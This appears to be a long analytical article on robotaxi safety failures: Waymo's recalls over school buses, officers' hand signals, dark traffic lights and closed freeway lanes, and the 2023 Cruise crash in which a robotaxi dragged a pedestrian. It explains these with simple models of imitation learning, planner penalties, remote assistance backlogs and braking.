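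Bot Mutiny reported that Waymo told reporters in November it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That period includes the last weeks of one school year and the first months of the next, so if the claim is complete, something has probably improved. The Austin recordings, later software or better instructions for remote staff may have contributed.

In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and pointed out that none of the incidents involved a collision. This could well be true. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came over seven weeks, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week, so they received one citation per 1.2 million miles. But a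 fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses its cars met and the share of human drivers who pass stopped buses in the same places. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates of improper passing by human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the company left them out of its filing.

### What recordings of human drivers teach

Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and only one was a Waymo car. While the Waymo car waited, three passenger vehicles passed in the lane beside the bus and a fourth passed in the lane beside the Waymo car. A fifth followed the Waymo car past the bus. People were presumably driving all five, and a developer who trained a car on a recording of the incident would give it five examples of illegal driving.

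In imitation learning, developers train a network to reproduce what recorded drivers did. Suppose that a share *p* of drivers in some situation pass the bus, and the network gives passing a probability *q*. The usual training method adjusts the network to minimise

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The network thus learns how often people break the rule. If 2 percent of drivers pass, a car that always chooses the likeliest action will stop. But the share may be much higher in some places, for example on the far side of a wide road. Where most drivers pass, the likeliest action is illegal. More recordings make the estimate of *p* more precise without moving it any closer to what the law requires.

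The prediction step needs to learn these violations so that it can predict when other drivers may pass a stopped bus, but the planner should not copy them. Developers can remove illegal manoeuvres from the planner's examples, penalise them in simulation, or check each planned path against traffic law, as Waymo says its validation layer does. A legal check still depends on perception, so it cannot hold a car at a school bus if the software has misread the bus's signals as off.

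A network trained on recordings may also wrongly learn to treat other drivers' behaviour as permission to pass, because when traffic flows around a stopped vehicle, that vehicle is usually parked or broken down. Other cars getting through a flooded lane is useful evidence that the lane is passable, but what other drivers do around a school bus is not evidence of whether passing it is allowed.

There is no public evidence that Waymo's cars learned from people to pass school buses, and the company attributes the original fault to other causes. Human violations still affect the standard by which Waymo judges itself, because it compares its cars with human drivers. That comparison is reasonable for estimating overall risk, but it does not excuse illegally passing a school bus, just as a human driver cannot escape a ticket by pointing out that others did the same.

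### Officers who direct traffic by hand

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had failed to stay stopped for hand signals at intersections where police or other emergency personnel were directing traffic, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire fleet. The other recall that day concerned closed freeway lanes.

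Waymo has described one event in which a car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision resulted, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Press coverage of the recall gives no total for such events, so it is unclear whether this was an isolated case.

The car had detected the officer and obeyed, so it could evidently read at least some hand signals. Most likely, it lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. If the software checks for a signal afresh at every moment, it treats an intersection with a hidden officer as an ordinary one and goes back to following the traffic light, driving on if the light is green.

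If a car drove on because a passing bus hid the officer who had signalled it to stop, that would be a failure of memory, as in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions. An officer's signal to stop remains in force until the officer changes it or leaves, so the software needs a rule for how long to retain it. A 12-metre bus crossing the car's line of sight at 5 metres per second hides the officer for 2.4 seconds, so one second would be too short. Several minutes would leave the car standing long after the officer had gone. A better rule would depend on why the officer is out of sight. If the car can see that the place where the officer stood is empty, the officer has probably left, but if a bus blocks the view, the instruction still applies.

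Waymo finished installing the repair on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. It said the update helps the cars respond better to manual commands, but it has not disclosed what changed. More recordings of officers would help the cars recognise gestures. They would help less with this collision, because they would have to include many moments in which something hides the officer just when the instruction matters. Developers can easily simulate such moments by placing a bus between the car and the officer. They could also write the memory rule directly, without new examples.

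The car also has to decide whose signals to obey. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A uniform or reflective vest is useful evidence of authority, but anyone can buy a vest. A car can sensibly obey almost anyone who signals it to stop, because stopping for an impostor usually does little harm. Before it drives through a red light, it should have stronger evidence, such as a police car parked at the junction or other traffic following the same directions.

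Hogan also asks what happens if police send a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. In California, such an order would conflict with the state's ban on Waymo's cars using its freeways. A human driver would normally follow the police order. A robotaxi could stop and ask remote assistance, but it would block the detour while it waited.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars' inability to operate without working signals.

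Waymo gave a different explanation after the outage. It said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California law requires, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote assistance to confirm that they should go. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

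A simple model with invented numbers shows how a shortage of staff can immobilise part of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road, remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and a moving car normally sends one request every 100 minutes. The staff receive about 10 requests a minute and answer them almost immediately. During a power cut, each moving car sends a request every 40 minutes, or 25 a minute for the whole fleet. Waiting cars send no new requests, so if *W* cars are waiting, the backlog changes at the rate

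d*W*/d*t* = (1,000 − *W*)/40 − 20.

The backlog stops growing at *W* = 200, when a fifth of the fleet is standing still and each request takes 10 minutes to answer, although demand initially exceeded capacity by only a quarter. About 155 cars are already waiting after one hour. Reality could be worse than the model, because stopped cars delay other traffic and may need further help.

Requesting confirmation is a reasonable precaution when one traffic light has failed. The system's weakness was apparently its designers' assumption that requests would be spread out over time. Human drivers also hesitate at dark lights, but they do not all depend on the same group of people for permission to continue. More recordings of dark intersections might have reduced the number of requests by making each car more confident. They would not have shown the company what happens when hundreds of cars send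 requests at once, but a simulation of the whole service could have.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This is a sensible fix because a district-wide power cut explains a dark traffic light, and a remote agent can add little to that information. The fix does not address other events that might cause many cars to request help at once, such as an earthquake or a mobile network failure.

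Recordings of human drivers are more useful at crowded intersections with stop signs than at school buses. The law sets the order in which cars should cross, but when several arrive together, drivers settle the order by nodding, waving or edging forward. A car that follows the written rule and never edges forward may wait a very long time. Its developers have to teach it how people negotiate without also teaching it to skip the stop.

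### Are the laws unclear?

The laws in these cases are mostly clear. According to NewsNation, Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and its lights flashing, and to wait until the bus moves again. East Oltorf Street is undivided, so drivers in both directions had to stop. Learner drivers have to know that a dark traffic light calls for a stop, and an officer's instruction overrides a traffic light. Waymo's cars evidently had some version of each rule, because they stopped for buses, followed an officer and crossed thousands of dark signals. The failures arose when the software had to decide whether a rule outranked another duty, remember the rule while something blocked the view, or confirm that it applied.

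Waymo's account of the original school bus fault deserves some weight because it gives a specific mechanism, which recall filings often lack. Waymo also had a good reason to make its cars clear the way for priority vehicles, since a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine can delay a rescue. But the software applied that general duty where a more specific one should have prevailed. The law does not let a driver pass a school bus to get out of its way.

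A harder case would be a fire engine that comes up behind a car stopped for a school bus. The driver has to make room without driving past the children, perhaps by moving a few feet towards the curb and stopping again. State laws require both, but the driver has to judge how to do both from the width of the road and the position of the children. Waymo's revised ranking would keep the car away from the children, but it might also delay the fire engine.

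## Why did robotaxis enter closed freeway lanes again after a recall?

A wrong ranking also contributed to Waymo failures on freeways in 2026. Waymo's cars drove into lanes that construction crews had closed, first in April and May, and again in October and November after the company repaired the software.

### The spring closures

On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19. In a June filing, Waymo told NHTSA that these events happened because the cars did not recognise the signs. It also described the construction zones as pre-planned, so it could probably have learned of the closures in advance.

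A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger's video of a car speeding through cones and past police.

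Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 its safety board decided on recall 26E035. None of the 13 events caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

### How a planner can detect a closure and still enter it

Waymo said the Bay Area events happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

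Cones are easy to detect individually, but the software has to infer a lane closure from the whole row. If cones stand 20 metres apart, each gap is about four car lengths long. A planner that only avoids solid objects can steer through a gap without touching anything, so the car may enter the closed lane even if perception labels every cone correctly.

The second cause can put a car in a closed lane even when the software suspects a closure. Waymo has not published how its planner ranks hazards, but a simple model with penalties shows how this could happen. Let *p* be the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, and *K* the penalty for driving in a closed lane. Let *H* be the extra penalty for staying in the open lane, where the car may have to brake hard for a queue or squeeze in beside merging traffic. The car enters the closed lane if *pK* < *H*, or

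*p* < *H* / *K*.

Suppose *K* is 100. On a quiet road *H* might be 10, and the car stays out if it is more than 10 percent sure of the closure. In a dense merge *H* might be 70, and a car that is 60 percent sure of the closure will still drive in. The two causes can therefore combine to send a car into a closed lane even if neither the recognition nor the ranking is very wrong. The model also fits Slade's description of the merging lanes, although one passenger's impression is weak evidence about the software.

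A closed lane is usually empty near its entrance, so it carries few other penalties. Once inside, the car can leave only by crossing the cones again and merging with slower traffic, so the same comparison may favour staying in the lane, where there is nothing nearby to slow down for. This could explain why the cars drove "at speed" in the construction zones. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so a planner that compares paths over the next eight seconds evaluates about 230 metres of road. Workers half a kilometre ahead would add nothing to the penalty for staying in the lane.

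Forbidding closed lanes altogether could be dangerous. If a crash suddenly blocks the open lane, swerving between the cones may be the safest choice, and a car that treats every stray cone as a barrier might stop in fast traffic. A high penalty for entering closed lanes keeps the emergency option available, provided that only an imminent collision can outweigh it. A queue or an awkward merge should not outweigh it, because the car can slow down and wait.

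### The June repair

When Waymo first reported the recall, it had no finished remedy. NHTSA's June 17 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists the freeway restriction as an interim measure. According to Waymo's amended filing of July 2, also published by NHTSA, the company began installing new software on June 16, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by June 29.

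The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones and ranked the zones higher relative to other hazards. In the model, the first change raises *p* and the second raises *K* relative to *H*, so both make the car less likely to enter. The update also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be in a construction zone. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 35 mph needs about 30 percent of the braking distance it would need at 65 mph.

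Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more for a car that had entered one. According to Barmann, the company said the new software included "advanced scene recognition". That may mean Waymo retrained a network, but it has not disclosed what examples it used. Thirteen failures would have been few examples to train on, but its cars had presumably passed many other closures without trouble, and developers can vary the position of cones in simulation.

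According to the filing, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Most likely, Waymo started with limited driving in June and brought back ordinary passenger trips a month later.

### The autumn closures

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to Rivers. On November 6, the company had released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The wording suggests that the update mainly kept cars away from known closures. If so, the three later incidents are weak evidence of whether the cars had become better at recognising cones.

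The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, described three Waymo cars entering an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These are probably the three cars from November 9. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the event to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places it in the previous week. The date matters because an event on November 5 would have come before the latest update.

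In the other incident the DMV cited, California Highway Patrol officers were clearing debris from Interstate 280 in San Francisco. They were using a traffic break, in which patrol cars move across the lanes to slow and hold the traffic behind them, and a Waymo car tried to get past. It used its turn signal at one point (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*), and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The officers closed the gap, and the car ended up back in line with the other traffic (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). Reports disagree on whether this happened on November 6 or a few days later.

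In a traffic break, patrol cars close the road, so no cones or signs are needed. Software that treats the two patrol cars as slow, erratic vehicles will look for a safe way around them. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The improvement may therefore not have applied on Interstate 280. Waymo has not explained what the software detected there.

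### The freeway ban and the second recall

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. The traffic break also contributed to the decision. Waymo may still carry passengers on surface streets.

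To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has not given a date for a decision.

Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California's order did not apply there. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports.

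On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for the closed lanes, together with the recall for officers' hand signals. The closed-lane recall had no final remedy. In the meantime, Waymo kept its cars away from the hazard, as it had after the flood in San Antonio. On November 30, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a permanent repair.

Press reports differ on the size of the second recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. Someone probably carried the smaller number over from the June filing, where it is the total. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving, and the November recall added the sixth generation. The difference of 617 is not necessarily the number of sixth-generation cars, because the fleet may also have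 grown.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closures either, bringing the total to 24 known entries without a crash. That record is only moderately reassuring, because even if each entry had a 12 percent chance of causing a collision, 24 in a row would pass without one about 5 percent of the time. Several of the cars probably entered the same closure on the same day, so the 24 entries are weaker evidence than 24 separate occasions would be.

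### Which kind of rarity is a closed lane?

Crews often close freeway lanes for repairs, and drivers learn to recognise cones and signs early. Waymo attributed the second recall to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal, but has not explained what was unusual about them.

The Bay Area closures in May fit two of the four kinds. One is the unusual configuration, because a different layout would probably have prevented some of the entries. If crews had blocked the lane with a continuous barrier, or set the cones too close together for a car to fit through, the software would not have had to infer the boundary. "Unusual" is a slightly odd word here, though, because cones have no single normal arrangement. Crews arrange them to suit the road, the work and the traffic.

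According to Waymo's explanation, removing the competing hazard might have prevented other entries. The cars had to stay out of the closed lane and avoid hazards in the open one, and the software ranked these duties wrongly. The cones also overrode what the map and painted lines indicated about the lane. Both points make this a case of rule ambiguity, even though the law was clear.

The Phoenix events are closer to rule ambiguity alone, because a temporary sign closed a ramp that the map presumably showed as open. They may also have involved a poorly learned object, if the network had trained on too few ramp closure signs. On Interstate 280, passing the patrol cars was wrong because of their authority, but they were also moving across the lanes in an unusual way. A careful driver would have stayed back from any vehicle doing that, even one without police markings.

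Sorting failures by kind of rarity works better for single events than for recalls, because one recall can cover different failures. In recall 26E035, cars missed signs and may also have entered closed lanes despite detecting the cones. A repair for one problem does not necessarily help with the other.

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025, so its training data probably included far fewer recordings of freeway closures than of city streets. That scarcity could also explain the wrong ranking if a network learned the ranking.

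### Why the entries recurred

The simplest explanation for the autumn events is that the June repair was incomplete. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised the school bus recall, had doubted Waymo's method of repair before the recurrence. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* argued that the company had kept operating after quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, and that more incidents had followed each time. He warned that a company can't expect to track every road hazard in real time.

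Koopman's argument is strong for closures that appear on no list. It is less conclusive about April and May, because the Phoenix cars missed ramp signs and the Bay Area cars drove between cones. The first fix may have worked for ramps but not covered driving between cones. By November, Waymo had also revised the software itself, so Koopman's criticism of temporary restrictions no longer explains the whole failure.

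New closure layouts could also have caused the recurrence. The repaired software might have handled every layout from the spring but failed on different spacing, lighting or lane shifts in the autumn. Descriptions of what happened on November 9 give this explanation little support, since cars again entered coned lanes on a Bay Area freeway, much as they had in May. But the descriptions don't include the positions of the cones, which could have differed in ways that affect a neural network.

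More freeway driving would produce more entries even if the software had improved. Suppose the cars passed 1,000 closures in the spring and entered 13, then passed 5,000 in the autumn and entered 11. The failure rate would have fallen from 1.3 percent to about 0.2 percent, although the number of entries hardly changed. If the cars had instead passed 1,000 closures in both periods, the rate would have fallen only to 1.1 percent, and the repair would have achieved very little. Waymo has not published the number of closures its cars passed in either period.

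The timing of the known events is hard to explain by mileage alone. From late July to November 9 is about 105 days, and all eleven events fell in the last 40, from October 1 onward. With steady driving and a constant failure rate, only about four would have fallen in that period. Freeway driving would have had to grow very steeply to account for the difference. However, Waymo may only have chosen to count from October 1, and there could have been earlier events.

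A later software update could also have weakened the construction-zone fix, much as an update exposed the school bus fault. The company has not reported such a cause for the freeway events, but it would be consistent with a gap between the return to freeways and the first known recurrence.

Waymo could tell these explanations apart by counting every closure its cars passed and replaying the closures in simulation with different software versions. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

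| Explanation | Entries per closure passed | Replays in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair | Similar to spring, or somewhat lower | The June software still fails on layouts like those of the spring |
| New layouts | Low for familiar layouts, high for new ones | The June software handles the spring closures but fails on the autumn ones |
| More freeway miles | Much lower than in spring | The June software fails occasionally on both |
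| Later software release | Low at first, higher after the release | The June software handles the autumn closures, but the later version fails |

Knowing each car's hardware generation would also help. If sixth-generation cars made most of the autumn entries, the June repair might have worked on the cars it was meant for, and the fault might be in how Waymo adapted the software to the newer sensors. The logs should also show whether each car recognised the closure before entering. In the model, a low *p* would suggest a fault in recognition, and a high *p* with an even higher *H* / *K* would suggest a fault in the ranking.

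An incomplete repair is the most likely explanation on the public evidence, because the cars made a similar mistake in a similar setting within months. Driving more miles may have made the remaining fault more visible, but it wouldn't cause the cars to enter closed lanes if the repaired software reliably kept them out.

Growth would also make any remaining fault more serious. Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to Maxwell. If freeway driving grew in proportion and the failure rate of October and early November persisted, Waymo's cars would enter closed lanes nearly ten times a week. Waymo's freeway tests with specialists at the wheel can help show whether a new repair lowers that rate, if the company counts every closure the cars handle correctly and every time a specialist has to take over.

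## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian after it had stopped?

None of the known freeway closure incidents led to a collision, but a driverless car also has to behave safely after one. In San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then began to pull over a twentieth of a second later, dragging her about 20 feet.

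Cruise (2024) released a redacted reconstruction of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, along with a law firm's review of the company's conduct. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* combines their timelines and disputes some of their judgements. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The times and speeds are probably reliable, because they come from video and sensor logs, but Cruise blacked out much of the explanation of its software.

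The table counts time from the moment the robotaxi touched the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's tracking of her breaks off | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
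| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Contact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | First stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The pullover begins | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault | |
| 8.8 | Final stop | 0 |

### Before contact

The two cars had waited side by side at a red light on Market Street, with the robotaxi in the right lane. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side. The woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

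While the pedestrian was in its lane, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed. Its software had correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating may still have broken a California rule, which leaves some room for interpretation, that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down or take other action to keep the pedestrian safe. The behavior may not have been isolated, since NHTSA had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

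At 4.8 seconds before contact, the paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own and found no conflict. According to Exponent, it did not account for a possible collision between the two. It therefore could not predict that a collision in the next lane might throw someone into the robotaxi's lane.

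The Nissan hit the woman at about 21.7 mph without braking. She stayed on it for 1.7 seconds, first on the hood and then on the roof, and within a second the robotaxi's software was losing track of her. The public report does not explain why. A person tumbling over a car doesn't look much like a pedestrian, and she was so close to the Nissan that the lidar may not have separated the two. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which discarded the history of an object it could still detect, Cruise's software lost the object itself. The robotaxi held its speed for more than a second after the Nissan hit her and then accelerated gently.

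### Could the robotaxi have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the woman if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. This is easy to check. If the car travels at speed *v*, has a distance *d* to stop in, and takes a time *τ* before the brakes respond, it needs a deceleration of

*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − *vτ*)).

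To stop within 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) from 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second), the car would need to brake at about 5.2 m/s², or 0.5 g, if it started braking immediately. After a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have only 4.9 metres left and would need about 0.7 g. Good brakes on dry asphalt can do this, since Tempe police measured 0.92 g for Uber's Volvo. Exponent's braking times of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds from about this speed also imply roughly 0.7 g.

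So the calculation is sound, but it leaves out the time any real system needs to detect her in the lane. If the robotaxi had reacted only to her landing, it would probably still have hit her. With the same assumptions, a braking request 0.2 seconds later would have reduced the speed at contact from 18.6 mph to about 11 mph. The robotaxi actually sent its first braking command more than half a second after she landed, and slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

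The collision in the next lane was a much better warning. When the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. Even if it had waited a full second before braking, it could have stopped in time with a deceleration of 2 m/s², which is ordinary in city traffic. This makes it hard to accept Exponent's conclusion that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. The conclusion is more convincing for a human driver, who typically needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then more than a second to brake.

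Koopman recommends treating a collision as a substantial risk when someone is hit nearby, because nobody can predict where the people and vehicles will end up. A car that slowed whenever this happened would lose almost no time, because such collisions are rare.

### The false side impact

The robotaxi finally braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, which it could do without recognising what was there. It still occasionally identified the woman until 0.3 seconds before contact, but it was no longer tracking her reliably.

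A separate part of the software, the collision detection subsystem, then determined the car's response. It estimated the collision's severity from the type of object, the point of impact on the car and other sensor readings. It classed each object as either a motor vehicle or other large object, or as everything else, which included vulnerable road users and unlabeled objects. Exponent therefore concluded that losing the label "pedestrian" did no harm at this step.

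The subsystem misidentified where the car had hit the woman. It located the impact using her track from just before contact, when she was so low and so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars. Only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the robotaxi instead of in front of it, and the subsystem classified the collision as a side impact. Because it rated this as less severe than a frontal impact, it ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

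A person can drop out of a roof-mounted lidar's view just before the car hits them. As a rough example with invented dimensions, suppose the lidar sits 1.8 metres above the road and 2 metres behind the front bumper, and the front edge of the hood is 0.9 metres high. The lowest line of sight over the hood reaches the road 2 metres ahead of the bumper. A person lying on the road, 30 centimetres high, disappears from view about 1.3 metres ahead of the bumper. At 18.6 mph, the car covers that distance in 0.16 seconds. Other sensors can cover part of the gap, but any roof-mounted sensor has a blind area of this kind.

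The left front wheel triggered the anti-lock brakes when it ran over the woman. That fits a frontal collision better than a side impact, but nothing in the public part of the report suggests that the software reclassified the collision.

Accounts differ on where the pedestrian was when the robotaxi hit her. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, a remote assistance worker saw her "flung onto hood of AV", and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the robotaxi's hood. In Exponent's reconstruction, she was already lying face down on the road. The reconstruction deserves more weight because it is based on several synchronised cameras, and the worker may have been describing the Nissan's hood.

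### The restart and the drag

After its first stop, the robotaxi was between the Nissan and a bicycle lane marked off by flexible posts. It was already in the outermost lane, so it could have completed its ordered manoeuvre by staying where it was. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept its position as a valid stop. Exponent treats this as a contributing factor and the false detection of a side impact as the root cause.

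Either correction might have prevented the dragging that evening, but correcting the map would have helped in fewer situations. A correct map would have kept the robotaxi still only because it happened to be in the right-hand lane. If it had hit the pedestrian one lane further left, the same diagnosis would have made it drive across the road with her underneath.

As the woman's body resisted the car's movement, a wheel slipped and the traction control system reacted. The left rear wheel's rotation diverged from that of the others, and 5.8 seconds after contact the system registered a degraded state, Cruise's term for a failure that limits a car's ability to drive. The degraded state ended the pullover. Exponent writes that it triggered an immediate stop, whereas Koopman describes a gradual one. Koopman's description seems more accurate, because a car that takes three seconds to stop, even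 from 7.7 mph, brakes at only about 0.12 g.

A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The robotaxi stopped because of an apparent mechanical fault, without recognising that a person was trapped. Without that apparent fault, it could have continued for up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to stop.

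Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was. A bystander had called the crews, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise had.

### Why pulling over became harmful

Pulling over is a sensible default after most minor collisions, because staying in the lane exposes passengers to the risk of a second crash and may delay an ambulance. San Francisco officials had also complained for months about stalled robotaxis, so Cruise had a commercial reason to clear the lane quickly. Koopman suspects this criticism influenced the design, although neither document confirms it.

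The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The industry standard defines this as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available. The definition does not cover the danger of reaching that stop. The robotaxi was already stable and stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. When it then moved to a place with less traffic risk, it created a far greater risk for the pedestrian underneath.

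Dragging a person is a far worse mistake than blocking a lane unnecessarily. If it is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute, the car should stay stopped for that minute unless it is more than 99.99 percent sure that nobody is under it or against it. A diagnosis based on one visible leg could not justify that much confidence.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff's advice after any detected collision, and not move at all until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it. Exponent similarly judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

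Waiting for remote assistance would not have guaranteed a good decision. A Cruise manager prepared to tell regulators that remote assistance had described the crash as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was allowed. Remote staff can also misjudge a scene, as the agent in Michigan did with the school bus in Austin. But according to the interview notes, a worker could see and hear the bumps, and the left-side camera showed the woman's legs, so a person looking at that camera's image would have had a good chance of stopping the manoeuvre.

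A car may have to move after a collision before anyone can check underneath it, for example to leave a railway crossing or get away from a fire. These exceptions are narrow enough for developers to write as separate rules, and they do not justify moving after every collision that appears minor.

### Why post-crash behaviour is hard to learn

The Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One event is a poor basis for a rate, but if that rate were typical, a company would have to drive about 500 million miles and injure 100 people to collect 100 examples. Minor collisions between vehicles are much more common. If developers trained a network on all their recorded collisions without correcting for this imbalance, it would mostly learn from crashes in which pulling over was harmless.

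A crash also changes what the car can sense. Exponent found no hardware failure in the robotaxi, and a blocked view alone was enough to mislead it. A harder crash might disable a lidar or knock a camera out of alignment. The network would then have to interpret readings unlike those in its training data while making an unfamiliar decision.

Even a complete recording of the San Francisco crash shows only the harm that followed when the car pulled over, not what would have happened if it had stayed where it was or waited ten seconds and then asked for help. Staying would clearly have been better there, but the best action is less obvious for a car that has hit someone on a dark freeway with traffic approaching. In ordinary driving, developers can compare thousands of similar situations in which drivers did different things, but they have no such collection for people trapped under cars.

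Recordings of human drivers do not fill this gap either, because a careful driver who has hit someone gets out and looks, which a driverless car cannot do. Imitating that driver would teach the car to stay still, but not when it could safely move again.

Simulation can replay one crash with several different responses. To be useful here, it has to reproduce how a body moves against a tyre and what the sensors detect close to the bumper. If it models a person as an upright shape that disappears after contact, it will leave out a person trapped under the car. Tests with dummies on a closed track can provide real sensor readings, although a dummy does not resist or call for help.

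Developers can write some of the needed behaviour as rules instead of having the car learn it from examples. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before it lost her a few metres away. A rule could say that the car must assume a person who disappears near it is still nearby, and must not move after a collision until it has accounted for that person. This resembles the memory rule for a traffic officer hidden behind a bus. The rule will sometimes hold a car in place after the person has safely walked away, but remote staff can release it.

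### Was it an extremely rare event?

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting pedestrians under a car or outside its immediate surroundings. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given its overall record. According to the law firm's review, Vogt reportedly called the crash extremely rare and an "edge case".

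Koopman replies that a fleet must respond reasonably to surprises that others cause, even if it is not to blame for them. The woman might, for instance, have noticed the Nissan and run back across the robotaxi's path. He also warns developers against using their own sense of what is realistic in place of methodical safety engineering. In one discussion, Cruise staff had called this kind of crash an "insane hypothetical".

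The disagreement is partly about what to count. The exact sequence, in which one car throws a pedestrian over its roof into the path of another, is rare, but the fault in the collision software did not depend on it. Cruise wrote that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, which could happen without a second car. Someone might fall while crossing, lie in the road drunk, or come off a bicycle.

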